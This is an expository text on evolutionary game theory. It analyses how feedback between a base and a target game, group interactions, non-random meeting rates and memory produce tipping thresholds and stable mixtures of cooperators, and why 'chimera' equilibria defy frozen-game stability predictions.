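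The map also does not have to be convex all the way. Quetti and colleagues suggest that mask wearing, testing and isolation may reinforce themselves once people expect them of one another, and that the effect may level off once most people comply. Such a response would be S-shaped. One S-shaped map is

f(ρ) = ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

which gives the target game a weight of 6% when 20% cooperate, 50% when half do and 94% when 80% do. With the games of the worked example, it produces a threshold at 0.118 and a stable mixture at 0.319. The threshold is almost the same as for ρ², since the two maps are similar at low shares, but the mixture is much lower because the S-shaped map rises faster in the middle. To predict whether a pair exists, a researcher would need to measure the response at low and moderate levels of cooperation, and evidence that it is weak at first would not be enough.

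### The same equilibria with their stability reversed

Changing the sign of every dilemma strength in the worked example makes the base game the Snowdrift game G(0.9, −0.1) and the target the Harmony game G(−1, −1). It also changes the sign of the payoff advantage at every share:

Δπ = 0.1 − ρ + 0.9ρ² + ρ³

The equilibria stay at 0.113 and 0.562, but the lower one is now stable and the upper one is the threshold. Full defection is unstable and full cooperation is stable.

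If 5% of the population cooperates at the start, cooperators earn 0.052 more than defectors and their share rises to 11.3%. If 50% cooperates at the start, cooperators earn 0.05 less than defectors and their share falls to the same 11.3%. Only populations that start with more than 56.2% cooperators reach full cooperation. At 60%, for example, cooperators earn 0.04 more than defectors.

Under linear feedback, the same two games lead to full cooperation from any mixed start, so the superlinear map is what prevents it here. In the Snowdrift game, cooperators do better than defectors only while they are few. In the Harmony game, they do better at any share, but this game has too little weight at moderate shares to keep cooperation growing. In the first version of their paper, Quetti and colleagues note that slow feedback can prevent full cooperation even when the target is the most favourable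 game.

The critical exponent is 1.47 again, and raising λ further makes it harder for the population to leave the low mixture. When λ = 3, the mixture is at 0.10 and the threshold is at 0.73.

The two cases would also require different interventions. In the first, a temporary campaign that raised cooperation from zero to 12% would be enough, because cooperation would then rise to 56% by itself. In the reverse case, cooperation is already at 11%, and a campaign would have to raise it above 56% before it would keep rising by itself.

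### When linear feedback is enough

Superlinear feedback is not the only way to get two interior equilibria in this model. To find all the linear cases, let u = ρ/(1 − ρ) be the number of cooperators per defector. Setting f = ρ and dividing Δπ by (1 − ρ)², which is positive and so does not affect the sign, gives a quadratic in u:

Δπ / (1 − ρ)² = −[D_r1 + (D_g1 + D_r2)u + D_g2u²]

Every positive root u corresponds to an interior equilibrium at ρ = u/(1 + u). There are two distinct positive roots exactly when D_r1 and D_g2 have the same sign, D_g1 + D_r2 has the opposite sign, and

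(D_g1 + D_r2)² > 4D_r1D_g2

If the target is G(1, 1), D_r1 must be positive and the last condition becomes

−D_g1 > 1 + 2√D_r1

This condition requires D_g1 to be below −1, as in the earlier example G(−4, 0.5). Therefore, no base game with strengths between −1 and 1 gives a pair.

A milder Prisoner's Dilemma than G(1, 1), the harshest in the range, can give a different result. With the Stag Hunt of the worked example, G(−0.9, 0.1), as the base and G(0.2, 0.2) as the target, linear feedback produces a threshold at 0.13 and a stable mixture at 0.77. If the target's two strengths are equal, linear feedback produces both whenever the strengths are below about 0.47. Quetti and colleagues' conclusion that a Stag Hunt base with a Prisoner's Dilemma target always ends in full defection under linear feedback therefore does not extend to all Prisoner's Dilemmas, because their calculation uses only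 G(1, 1).

A Stag Hunt target can also produce a pair. Take the weak Harmony game G(−0.2, −0.1) as the base and G(−1, 1) as the target. The advantages in the two games are

Δπ1 = 0.1 + 0.1ρ

Δπ2 = 2ρ − 1

and with linear feedback their average is

Δπ = 0.1 − ρ + 1.9ρ²

The first few cooperators benefit from the base game. As their share rises, the Stag Hunt gains weight while cooperators are still too rare to do well in it, and their advantage turns negative at a share of 0.134. It turns positive again at 0.392, when cooperators meet one another often enough. The equilibrium at 0.134 is stable, and the one at 0.392 is a threshold above which the population moves to full cooperation, the other stable outcome.

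Reversing all the signs gives a Prisoner's Dilemma base, G(0.2, 0.1), and a Snowdrift target, G(1, −1). The threshold is then at 0.134 and the stable mixture at 0.392, and full defection is the other stable state. The arrangement matches the superlinear example, but here the map is linear and the base game never favours cooperators. They gain from the Snowdrift game, where cooperating yields more than defecting when enough partners defect.

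Such pairs are fairly common in the linear model. Measured again by area on the plot, they occur for a third of the base games in the range with negative D_r when the target is G(−1, 1), and for a third of those with positive D_r when the target is G(1, −1), compared with 11% of Stag Hunts when λ = 2 and the target is G(1, 1).

Making the feedback superlinear can remove a pair of equilibria. For the Harmony base and Stag Hunt target above, f = ρ² keeps Δπ above 0.08 at every share, so any mixed start leads to full cooperation. The Stag Hunt has little weight at the low cooperator shares where it favours defection, so the base game keeps cooperation ahead there. The two equilibria exist only when λ is below about 1.17. The Prisoner's Dilemma base and Snowdrift target lead to full defection when λ = 2, because the Snowdrift game has too little weight at the low shares where it favours cooperation.

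Sublinear feedback can also preserve both a stable mixture and a threshold. When λ = 0.5, the Harmony base and Stag Hunt target have a stable mixture at a cooperator fraction of about 0.009 and a threshold at about 0.47. The mixture exists in the replicator equation, but it would probably not last in a small population, since 0.9% of 2,500 agents is only about 22 cooperators.

These cases contradict a general statement in Quetti and colleagues' main text that sublinear feedback does not qualitatively change the results of linear feedback, because the population converges to "a single class of equilibrium regardless of the initial condition". This is correct for G(1, 1) and G(−1, −1), the targets with which they test curved maps, if full defection and full cooperation count as one class, but it is not correct for all targets, even under linear feedback. In their supplement, they derive the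 conditions for two interior equilibria with Stag Hunt and Snowdrift targets, and describe populations that reach either a mixture or a uniform state depending on where they start.

Superlinearity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient in general for a threshold and a stable mixture. Within the model's range of strengths, it is necessary when the base game is a Stag Hunt and the target is as harsh as G(1, 1). Even then it is not sufficient, because the map must also be low enough at the shares where the Stag Hunt rewards cooperators.

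### Swapping the payoffs of the two strategies

The linear model of Chen and colleagues, in which the base game is the target with the two strategies' payoffs swapped, is a special case that needs no quadratic formula. The swap makes Δπ1 equal to −Δπ2, so the weighted average reduces to

Δπ = (2ρ − 1)Δπ2

The first factor gives the equilibrium at 1/2. If the target is a Snowdrift game or a Stag Hunt, the second factor adds that game's equilibrium, D_r2/(D_r2 − D_g2). If the two equilibria differ, one is stable and the other unstable. The table covers the four cases of this kind that Chen and colleagues simulate, all with R = 3 and S = 1.

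| Target | P | T | Unstable threshold | Stable mixture | Other stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | 0 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Full defection |
| Snowdrift | 0 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Full defection |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Full cooperation |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Full cooperation |

Chen and colleagues write at one point that all populations in the second case settle at the mixture. This contradicts their stability condition, under which full defection is stable whenever P is less than S. Populations that start with fewer than 40% cooperators therefore end in full defection.

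In the Snowdrift cases, raising T, the temptation to defect, from 3 to 4 lowers the stable mixture from full cooperation to one half, as one would expect. Above 4, the mixture stays at one half, but the threshold falls as 1/(T − 2), from 0.4 at T = 4.5 to 0.25 at T = 6. A greater temptation therefore allows more starting populations to sustain cooperation. This happens because the swap also makes T the reward for mutual cooperation in the base game, so raising T makes exploitation more profitable when cooperation is common and cooperation more profitable when it is rare.

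At T = 4, the two equilibria meet at 1/2, pass through each other and exchange stability, which is a transcritical bifurcation. Chen and colleagues conclude that equilibria never vanish in pairs in their model, which is true but depends on the swap being exact. Raising the base game's D_r by 10%, from the 1 that the swap requires when P = 0 to 1.1, replaces the exchange of stability with a sudden loss of both equilibria. By the condition for linear feedback, there are then no interior equilibria for any T between about 3.54 and 4.86, and every mixed start ends in full defection.

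The swapped matrix also appears in models where the weight of the target game is a separate quantity. Stella and Bauso use it in *The Impact of Irrational Behaviours in the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), where the weight is the state of a resource that cooperators restore and defectors deplete. At the interior equilibrium, the resource is half depleted, but cooperators need not make up half the population. They make up a third if each cooperator restores the resource twice as fast as each defector depletes it. In Chen and colleagues' model, the weight and the fraction of cooperators must both be one half.

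The grid simulations of the four cases in the table give very different results from the equation. For the Snowdrift target with T = 3.5, Chen and colleagues find that populations starting with more than roughly 15% cooperators settle near 20%, while those starting with fewer settle near 4%. In the equation, the threshold is 50% and the stable mixture is 67% cooperators. With T = 4.5, populations on the grid settle at about 15% or 2%. For both Stag Hunt targets, every simulated population reaches full cooperation, so there is no stable mixture.

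Chen and colleagues interpret the lower levels as low-cooperation states and conclude that the grid prevents full defection. However, each of their curves is an average of 20 runs, so a level of 4% could also mean that cooperators died out in 16 runs and settled at 20% in the other four. The final share of cooperators in each run would show whether full defection is still possible on the grid.

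## Group interactions that produce the same two equilibria

So far, Δπ has curved because the payoffs changed with the share of cooperators. Δπ can also curve when payoffs are fixed, if people interact in groups of three or more. In a group of four, a player has three partners, and the probability that all of them cooperate is ρ³. If the payoff depends on how many partners cooperate, Δπ can contain terms in ρ² and ρ³.

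### Counting sign changes

For groups of more than five, Δπ = 0 generally has no exact algebraic solution. A short list of numbers is often enough to show how many equilibria are possible, though, as Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) explain in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*. Take a player with n partners, and let d_k be what the player gains by switching from defection to cooperation when k of the partners cooperate. In a large population with random groups, the payoff advantage is the average of these gains, weighted by how likely each k is:

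Δπ = Σ C(n, k) ρ^k (1 − ρ)^(n−k) d_k

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k partners out of n, and the sum runs from k = 0 to k = n. A two-player game has only two gains, d_0 = −D_r and d_1 = −D_g, so the formula gives a straight line.

The number of interior equilibria equals the number of sign changes in the ordered sequence of gains, ignoring zeros, or falls short of it by an even number (a point where Δπ touches zero without crossing counts twice). This is because Δπ at each share averages neighbouring gains, which can remove a sign change but cannot create one. The first and last gains also fix the sign of Δπ near ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, so they determine whether full defection and full cooperation are stable.

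| Signs of the gains, from k = 0 to k = n | Interior equilibria |
|---|---|
| All negative or all positive | None |
| Positive, then negative | One stable mixture |
| Negative, then positive | One unstable threshold |
| Negative, positive, negative | A threshold with a stable mixture above it, or none |
| Positive, negative, positive | A stable mixture with a threshold above it, or none |

Others had already noticed that the number of sign changes limits the number of equilibria. Peña and colleagues add that the two numbers are either equal or differ by an even number, and they work out which equilibria are stable. With two sign changes, there can therefore be either two equilibria or none, and the signs alone do not determine which.

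### Squared feedback as a four-player game

The feedback map f(ρ) = ρ² can represent a group interaction in which each player meets one partner and observes two other randomly chosen people. The player and the partner play the target game if both of those people cooperate, which happens with probability ρ², and the base game otherwise. Each payoff depends on three other people, so this is a four-player game with fixed payoffs. Its Δπ is exactly that of the model with λ = 2.

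The gains for the earlier worked example, with base game G(−0.9, 0.1) and target G(1, 1), follow from listing who the partner might be.

| Cooperators among the other three | What the player faces | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Base game against a defector | −0.10 |
| 1 | Base game; the partner is the cooperator in one case out of three | (0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.23 |
| 2 | Base game against a cooperator in two cases, target game against a defector in the third | (0.9 + 0.9 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.27 |
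| 3 | Target game against a cooperator | −1.00 |

The signs of the gains change twice, which allows the threshold at 0.113 and the stable mixture at 0.562. Under linear feedback, the player observes only one other person, and the gains are −0.10, −0.05 and −1.00. The middle gain is the average of 0.9, when the partner cooperates and the observed person defects, and −1, when the partner defects and the observed person cooperates. All three gains are negative, so full defection is the only stable outcome.

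The base game G(−0.5, 0.5) needs an exponent of about 4.7 to produce a pair of equilibria. Under squared feedback, its gains are −0.50, −0.17, 0 and −1.00. None is positive, so we can rule out a pair at this exponent without searching for the critical one. For the base game G(−0.9, 0.3), the gains under squared feedback are −0.30, 0.10, 0.27 and −1.00. They change sign twice, but Δπ peaks just below zero, at about −0.008, so defection still takes over.

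Any whole-number exponent λ has a similar interpretation, with λ observed people and a group of λ + 2. An exponent such as 1.5 has no such interpretation, because Δπ is then not a polynomial. The observed people must also be a random sample. If they tend to behave like the partner, the probabilities change and no longer match ρ².

Players in the four-player game do not need to know how common cooperation is in the population, and no institution has to adjust the payoffs. The share of cooperators still follows the same path as in the feedback model, so we could not tell from records of that share over time which model describes a population.

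### Thresholds and shared risks

A more familiar source of two sign changes is a public goods game, in which cooperators pay a cost and the whole group benefits. In a threshold game, the group receives the benefit only if at least M of its N members contribute. A contribution therefore changes the outcome only when exactly M − 1 others contribute. Otherwise the contributor pays the cost without gaining anything from it, because the group would miss or reach the threshold regardless.

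If one contributor is enough (M = 1), the gains start positive and then turn negative, giving a stable mixture as in Snowdrift. If everybody must contribute (M = N), only the last gain is positive, and the game works like a Stag Hunt. For any M in between, the gains are negative, then positive, then negative again. Peña and colleagues prove that a threshold and a stable mixture exist in this case whenever the cost is below a critical level. This holds however the cost varies with the number of contributors, as long as it is always positive.

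In the collective-risk version, players try to avert a loss. Each player has an endowment b and can contribute c towards a common target. If fewer than M players contribute, everybody loses the endowment with probability p. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets*, add further assets a that are lost at the same time. They compare this to farmers along a river who fail to build a dam and lose their houses and fields as well as the harvest. A decisive contribution saves p(a + b) on average, which gives

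Δπ = p(a + b) C(N − 1, M − 1) ρ^(M−1) (1 − ρ)^(N−M) − c

Their example has groups of five, a target of three contributors and a cost of 10% of the endowment. The probability that exactly two of the other four contribute is 6ρ²(1 − ρ)². It reaches its maximum of 3/8 when half the population cooperates, so a pair of equilibria requires p(a + b) × 3/8 > c. Without extra assets, the risk must exceed about 27%. The table shows the equilibria calculated from the formula for several cases.

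| Probability of loss | Extra assets | Unstable threshold | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | none |
| 20% | equal to the endowment | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 50% | none | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 100% | none | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Higher stakes widen the gap between the two equilibria but do not change the stability of the states in which everyone or no one contributes. A lone contributor in a group of five achieves nothing even if the loss is certain, and when all five contribute, any one of them can stop without endangering the target. The two equilibria first appear when the share of contributors is (M − 1)/(N − 1), where a contribution is most likely to be decisive. *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game* (2023) derives the same condition for the case where the loss is certain, in a model where the risk can change.

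The same two equilibria arise without a sharp threshold if the benefit follows an S-shaped curve, with each extra contributor at first adding more than the last and later adding less. Such curves are common in biology, according to *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods* (Archetti, 2018), because the effect of a molecule is usually an S-shaped function of its concentration. The paper's main application is to cancer cells that secrete growth factors, which neighbouring cells can use whether or not they produce any.

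One of his examples has groups of ten cells, a benefit that rises fastest when 40% of them are producers, and a production cost of 10% of the maximum benefit. Solving it gives a threshold at about 13% producers and a stable mixture at about 65%. If the cost fell below about 4% of the maximum benefit, even a lone producer would gain from its own output. The threshold would then disappear, and producers could spread from any starting share.

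### Returns that only rise or only fall

If each additional contributor adds more to the benefit than the one before, and the cost is constant, the gain from cooperating rises with the number of other contributors. It changes sign at most once, from negative to positive, so the only possible interior equilibrium is unstable, as in a Stag Hunt. If each additional contributor adds less than the one before, the gain falls, and the only possible interior equilibrium is a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

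Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, study a simple case. Cooperators each pay c into a pool, a factor multiplies the total, and all N members split the result. The factor changes in equal steps from r_1, when there is one contributor, to r_N, when everybody contributes. The pool's total return is therefore quadratic in the number of contributors, but the gain from adding one more contributor is linear, and so is the payoff advantage:

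Δπ = c[(r_1 + 2ρ(r_N − r_1))/N − 1]

In a group of eight, suppose the multiplication factor changes linearly as the number of cooperators increases from one to eight. If it rises from 3 to 7, then Δπ = c(ρ − 0.625), which is a Stag Hunt with a threshold at 62.5% cooperators. If it falls from 9 to 1, the population has a stable mixture with 6.25% cooperators. Group interaction alone therefore does not make Δπ nonlinear in ρ, even when the returns are nonlinear.

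Switching to cooperation can raise a player's payoff even though defectors always earn c more than the cooperators in their own group. The switch changes the size of the pool, and the player gains if this raises their own share of the return by more than c, although the remaining defectors gain more.

Random changes of strategy can make the outcome look like coexistence. Hauert and McAvoy add a small probability that a player switches strategy regardless of payoff, and find that a fold then creates two extra equilibria once returns rise steeply enough. With the factor that rises from 3 to 7, c = 1 and a 1% rate of random switching, their equation has stable mixtures at about 2% and 97% cooperators and a threshold at 64%. Both mixtures persist because random switching keeps bringing back the rarer strategy, not because the payoffs sustain them. A lasting minority of defectors therefore does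 not by itself show that defectors and cooperators earn the same.

Superlinear group benefits therefore differ from superlinear feedback. They make cooperating more attractive all the way to full cooperation, whereas the gains from cooperating in the four-player game rise from −0.10 to 0.27 and then drop to −1.00. So evidence that benefits accelerate as more people contribute would suggest a tipping point, but not a stable mixture above it.

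### Populations with pairs and larger groups

Many populations contain groups of different sizes. Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023), in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, start with a Prisoner's Dilemma between pairs and replace a fraction q of the games with three-player games. The payoffs stay the same when a player's two partners act alike. The new case is a player with one cooperating and one defecting partner. Let h be what this player gains by cooperating. In the notation used here, their critical fraction of three-player games is

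q_c = (√D_g + √D_r)² / (D_g + D_r + 2h)

Above this fraction, the population has an unstable threshold and a stable mixture. In their main example, both dilemma strengths are 0.5 and h is 2.5, so the critical fraction is 1/3, and the payoff advantage is

Δπ = 6qρ(1 − ρ) − 0.5

When half the games have three players, the threshold lies at 0.21 and the mixture at 0.79. When all the games have three players, the values are 0.09 and 0.91. Simulations of 1,000 players on a random network, each in about 20 games, agree closely with these predictions.

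The sign-change rule also applies to this mixture of group sizes, because a pair is equivalent to a trio whose third member has no effect. The combined gains are −0.5, 3q − 0.5 and −0.5. The middle gain turns positive when q exceeds 1/6, but the equilibria don't appear until q reaches 1/3. For fractions between 1/6 and 1/3, there are therefore two sign changes but no equilibria.

Civilini and colleagues present higher-order interactions, meaning interactions among more than two players at once, as a new explanation for the survival of cooperation. Their result depends largely on h, the payoff a player gains by cooperating when one of its two partners cooperates and the other defects. Even if every game had three players, a pair of equilibria would require h to be greater than √(D_g D_r), which is 0.5 here. Their value of 2.5 is five times that, so a player in this position gains five times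 as much from cooperating as it would lose by cooperating in a pair. If h is negative, adding three-player games cannot make cooperation survive. The explanation therefore depends on whether real groups reward the second cooperator this strongly, which the number of players does not determine.

*Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Chen, Wu and Guan, 2025) extends this model with local feedback. When a pair or trio has fewer than two cooperators, its members benefit less from each other's cooperation. A single defector therefore reduces the benefit in a pair but not in a trio, where the other two members still cooperate.

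With a cost of cooperating of 0.1, a reduction of 0.2 and h = 0.1 before the reduction, pairs alone play a Stag Hunt with a threshold at 50% cooperators. Trios alone have a threshold at 15% and a stable mixture at 85%, so cooperation can take hold from a smaller initial share than in pairs, but some defectors remain.

Group size and curvature can also work against each other. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, use a public goods game in which each additional cooperator adds w times as much to the benefit as the one before. For groups of size ℓ,

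Δπ = (b/ℓ)(1 + (w − 1)ρ)^(ℓ−1) − c

where b is the contribution of the first cooperator and c is the cost. With one group size, Δπ only rises (w > 1) or only falls (w < 1), so there is at most one interior equilibrium. Mixing two sizes makes no difference to this as long as w is on the same side of 1 for both. If returns diminish in one size and accelerate in the other, two equilibria can appear.

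For example, suppose 90% of games are pairs in which the second cooperator adds half as much as the first, and 10% are trios in which each cooperator adds three times as much as the one before. If b is 2.1 times the cost, the population has a stable mixture at about 9% cooperators and a threshold at 60%, above which it moves to full cooperation. With these values of w, the mixture and the threshold exist together only when b is between about 2.07 and 2.14 times the cost.

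This is the reverse of the order in the superlinear example, where the threshold lies below the mixture. No combination of group sizes in the model produces that order, because Δπ for every size is either a straight line or a curve that bends upwards, and a weighted average of these can fall and then rise but cannot rise and then fall. The benefit within a group would need a different form, such as an S-shaped curve, to put the threshold below the mixture.

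Networks can add further stable states. Llabrés and colleagues simulate 2,400 players, a few of whom take part in far more games than the rest, and find cases with two mixed states alongside full defection or full cooperation. The starting share of cooperators no longer predicts the outcome by itself on such a network. When 5% of the population cooperates at the start, cooperation takes over at lower benefits if these initial cooperators are the best-connected players than if they are the least connected.

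### Pairs that meet at unequal rates

Two equilibria can also arise from an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma between pairs if encounters are not random. In the model of Taylor and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Non-Uniform Interaction Rates*, two cooperators meet at a relative rate m_C, two defectors at a rate m_D, and a cooperator and a defector at a rate of 1. A player's success is the average payoff per meeting. The partners of a cooperator and of a defector then differ, and the average payoffs become

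π_C = (m_C ρR + (1 − ρ)S) / (m_C ρ + 1 − ρ)

π_D = (ρT + m_D(1 − ρ)P) / (ρ + m_D(1 − ρ))

Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) used the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs and m_C = m_D, the two equilibria exist when like meets like at more than about 2.44 times the rate of mixed meetings. They first appear together, at a fold, when 41% of the population cooperates. At a relative rate of 3, the threshold is at 21% cooperators and the stable mixture is at 66%.

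Suppose 40% of the population cooperates at that rate. Two thirds of a cooperator's meetings are with other cooperators, compared with 18% of a defector's. Cooperators therefore earn 2.0 per meeting and defectors about 1.73, although defecting would earn more in any single meeting.

This sorting fails when either strategy is very rare. A lone cooperator has no other cooperators to meet, however high m_C is, and a lone defector meets only cooperators. Full defection therefore remains stable and full cooperation unstable at any finite rates. Skyrms's point that cooperation in a true Prisoner's Dilemma requires non-random encounters still holds, but in this model a moderate tendency for like to meet like is not enough.

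What counts is the product m_C m_D, so keeping defectors among themselves helps cooperation as much as bringing cooperators together. Shehata (2011), in *On stability in dynamical Prisoner's dilemma game with non-uniform interaction rates*, works out the condition for the simplest Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner b:

m_C m_D > ((b + c)/(b − c))²

If the benefit is three times the cost, the product must exceed 4. In Snowdrift and Stag Hunt games, unequal meeting rates move the existing equilibrium but do not add another.

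### Pairwise encounters with memory

*Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (Villegas and Meloni, 2026) reproduces the three-player results of Civilini and colleagues using only events with at most two participants, so those results do not require three players either. When two cooperators meet, they can leave behind a short-lived record, and a defector who later comes across it can become a cooperator.

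If records fade as fast as meetings create them, their density settles at ρ², the probability that two random people both cooperate. A chain of two encounters thus has the same effect as meeting two cooperators at once. Something must also hold cooperation back when it is common. A defector who encounters one of these records can leave a second kind, which turns cooperators into defectors and has a density of ρ²(1 − ρ). Only some payoffs require a third kind, left when a cooperator meets a defector.

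When the records fade quickly, the cooperator share follows

dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)[g + (k_1 − k_3)ρ − k_2ρ²]

Here g is a built-in bias towards copying cooperators (negative in a Prisoner's Dilemma), and k_1, k_2 and k_3 are the strengths of the three kinds of record. With g = −0.05, k_1 = k_2 = 0.3 and k_3 = 0, the bracket is zero at 0.21 and 0.79, the same shares as in the game of Civilini and colleagues when half the groups are trios. How long the records last does not affect the equilibria, but it can affect their stability, and very slow inhibitory records can destabilise the upper mixture. In simulated finite populations, the size of the threshold also matches the group game.

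A threshold, a stable mixture and a sudden jump between them therefore show only that cooperation reinforces itself nonlinearly. The cause could be a group payoff, a response of the whole population, selective meeting or memory, so these features are not evidence of group interaction. Pérez-Reche (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* for a wider range of models, including contagion and synchronisation.

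The pairwise model does not make group models redundant. Its records are separate entities that anyone can encounter, and they change people's strategies directly, without any comparison of payoffs. The model matches the dynamics of the three-player game but does not explain why a self-interested player would respond to the records in this way. It also needs extra variables and conversion rates to replace one additional row of payoffs. *When higher-order interactions matter* (Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli, 2026) makes the general point that removing groups from a model can merely shift the complexity elsewhere, and that keeping them may give a simpler description.

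To identify the mechanism, a researcher would have to intervene, and Villegas and Meloni suggest separating simultaneous exposure from accumulated memory. For example, an experiment could let people meet only in pairs, first with a record of recent encounters and then without one. Memory would be sustaining the stable mixture if it survived only with the record, while a mixture that appeared only when three people acted together would depend on group interaction.

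## Why the game played at equilibrium mispredicts stability

In the worked example with squared feedback, the population settles at 56.2% cooperators and returns there after every small disturbance. The game at that point is about G(−0.30, 0.38), a Stag Hunt. Cooperators and defectors earn the same, so the population must be at the Stag Hunt's mixed equilibrium, which is unstable. A researcher who measured only these payoffs might therefore expect any small disturbance to grow until everybody cooperates or everybody defects. This mismatch makes the example a chimera game. Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025) described the equilibria of such games as "apparently irrational" in the first version of their paper, *Chimera games emerging from coevolutionary dynamics with endogenous feedbacks*.

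The textbook result behind the researcher's argument is correct. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, derives it by showing that a small group of newcomers who only hunt stag, or only hunt hare, would earn more than the incumbents at the Stag Hunt's mixed equilibrium. But the derivation assumes that the payoff matrix stays the same when the newcomers arrive, and with feedback they change it.

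Suppose the share of cooperators rises from 0.562 to 0.60. Under the old payoffs, cooperators would earn 0.026 more than defectors, and their share would keep growing. But this rise also increases the weight of the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0.32 to 0.36, which changes the game to G(−0.22, 0.42). Under the new payoffs, cooperators earn 0.040 less than defectors, so their share falls back.

### A threshold that moves with the population

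The game at 0.60 is still a Stag Hunt, so the mixture's stability does not come from a change in the class of game. Instead, the Stag Hunt's threshold changes. This threshold, D_r/(D_r − D_g), is the share of cooperators above which they would earn more than defectors if the payoffs stayed fixed.

| Cooperator share | Game in force | Threshold of that game | Direction of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
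| 0.10 | G(−0.88, 0.11) | 0.11 | Falls |
| 0.35 | G(−0.67, 0.21) | 0.24 | Rises |
| 0.50 | G(−0.43, 0.33) | 0.43 | Rises |
| 0.562 | G(−0.30, 0.38) | 0.562 | At rest |
| 0.60 | G(−0.22, 0.42) | 0.66 | Falls |
| 0.65 | G(−0.10, 0.48) | 0.83 | Falls |

Near the stable mixture, each extra percentage point of cooperators raises the threshold by about 2.4 points. A population that gains a few cooperators therefore falls below the threshold, and one that loses a few ends up above it. Near the unstable equilibrium at 0.113, an extra percentage point raises the threshold by only 0.23 points. A population that gains a few cooperators there ends up above the threshold, as it would near the mixed equilibrium of an ordinary Stag Hunt.

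### The two parts of the slope

An equilibrium is stable if Δπ falls as the share of cooperators rises. Because the dilemma strengths now vary with the share, differentiating Δπ = −(1 − ρ)D_r − ρD_g gives two parts:

dΔπ/dρ = (D_r − D_g) − [(1 − ρ)ΔD_r + ρΔD_g]f′(ρ)

Here ΔD_r and ΔD_g are the target game's strengths minus the base game's, and f′ is the slope of the feedback map. The first part, D_r − D_g, is the slope of Δπ in the frozen game, the equilibrium game with its payoffs held fixed. The rest is the feedback part. It equals f′(Δπ2 − Δπ1), where f′ is how fast the target game gains weight and Δπ2 − Δπ1 is the difference between the payoff advantages of cooperating in the two games.

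In the example, ΔD_r is 0.9, ΔD_g is 1.9 and f′ is 2ρ. At the upper equilibrium, which is the stable mixture, the frozen part is 0.38 + 0.30 = 0.68. The square bracket is 1.46 and f′ is 1.12, so the feedback part is −1.64 and the total slope is −0.96. At the lower equilibrium, the frozen part is 0.99 and the feedback part is −0.23, so the total slope is 0.76. The feedback part is negative at both equilibria, but it is large enough to make the total slope negative, and the equilibrium stable, only at the upper one, partly because f′ is five times as large there.

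Quetti and colleagues derive the same split for linear feedback when they analyse delays. In their example with base game G(−0.9, −0.7) and target G(1, 1), the frozen part is 0.11 and the feedback part is −1.79, so the frozen game's pull away from the mixture is only about 6% as strong as the feedback part. With squared feedback it is more than a third as strong, which makes the mismatch harder to dismiss.

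At an equilibrium, the two games' contributions to Δπ cancel, so the feedback part simplifies to f′Δπ2/(1 − f). Feedback therefore stabilises the equilibrium if defectors earn more than cooperators in the target game at that share, and destabilises it if cooperators earn more.

This explains where chimera games can occur. A stable mixture whose equilibrium game is a Stag Hunt needs a negative feedback part, so the target game must favour defectors at that share of cooperators. The Harmony target G(−1, −1) never does, and Quetti and colleagues find no chimera games with it. Nor do they find any with linear feedback and the Snowdrift target G(1, −1). That target favours defectors only when more than half the population cooperates, but base games with strengths between −1 and 1 can produce a Stag Hunt at equilibrium only when less than half does. The Stag Hunt target G(−1, 1) favours defectors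 below one half and does give chimera games, including the earlier example with base game G(−0.2, −0.1), whose stable mixture at 0.134 has the equilibrium game G(−0.31, 0.05).

The equilibrium game alone does not determine the feedback part. A second population with squared feedback could have the same share of cooperators, 56.2%, and the same four payoffs, those of G(−0.30, 0.38), but have the base game G(0.02, 1.02) and the target G(−1, −1). The feedback part is −1.64 in the first population and +1.64 in the second, so the first stays at the mixture, while the second leaves it after even the slightest disturbance.

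The game can even be a Stag Hunt at every share and still have a stable mixture. One example combines the base game G(−0.9, 0.1) and the target G(−0.1, 0.9), two Stag Hunts with thresholds at 0.1 and 0.9, through the S-shaped map ρ²/(ρ² + (1 − ρ)²). Every blend of the two is also a Stag Hunt, but the payoff advantage crosses zero three times, at 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887. At 0.5 the frozen part is 1 and the feedback part is −1.6, so that equilibrium is stable. Full defection and full cooperation are also stable, as expected in a Stag Hunt, but any population that starts between 0.113 and 0.887 settles at 0.5. Linear feedback could not produce this, because Δπ would be a parabola that starts below zero and ends above it, and so crosses zero only once.

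### Freezing the payoffs

Suppose the population in the main example is at its stable mixture and an authority fixes all four payoffs at their current values, perhaps to protect an arrangement that seems to work. The population then plays the frozen game. Nothing changes at first, because both strategies still earn the same at exactly 56.2%.

If a few cooperators then leave and their share drops to 0.55, the remaining cooperators earn 0.008 less than defectors, whereas with feedback they would have earned 0.011 more. Their share keeps falling and reaches 1% after about 30 units of time in the replicator equation. If the share instead rises to 0.57, cooperators earn 0.005 more than defectors, whereas with feedback they would have earned 0.008 less. Their share keeps rising and passes 99% after about 35 units. By fixing the payoffs, the authority has removed the feedback that kept the mixture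 stable, although payoffs measured on the day of the freeze would be the same with or without it.

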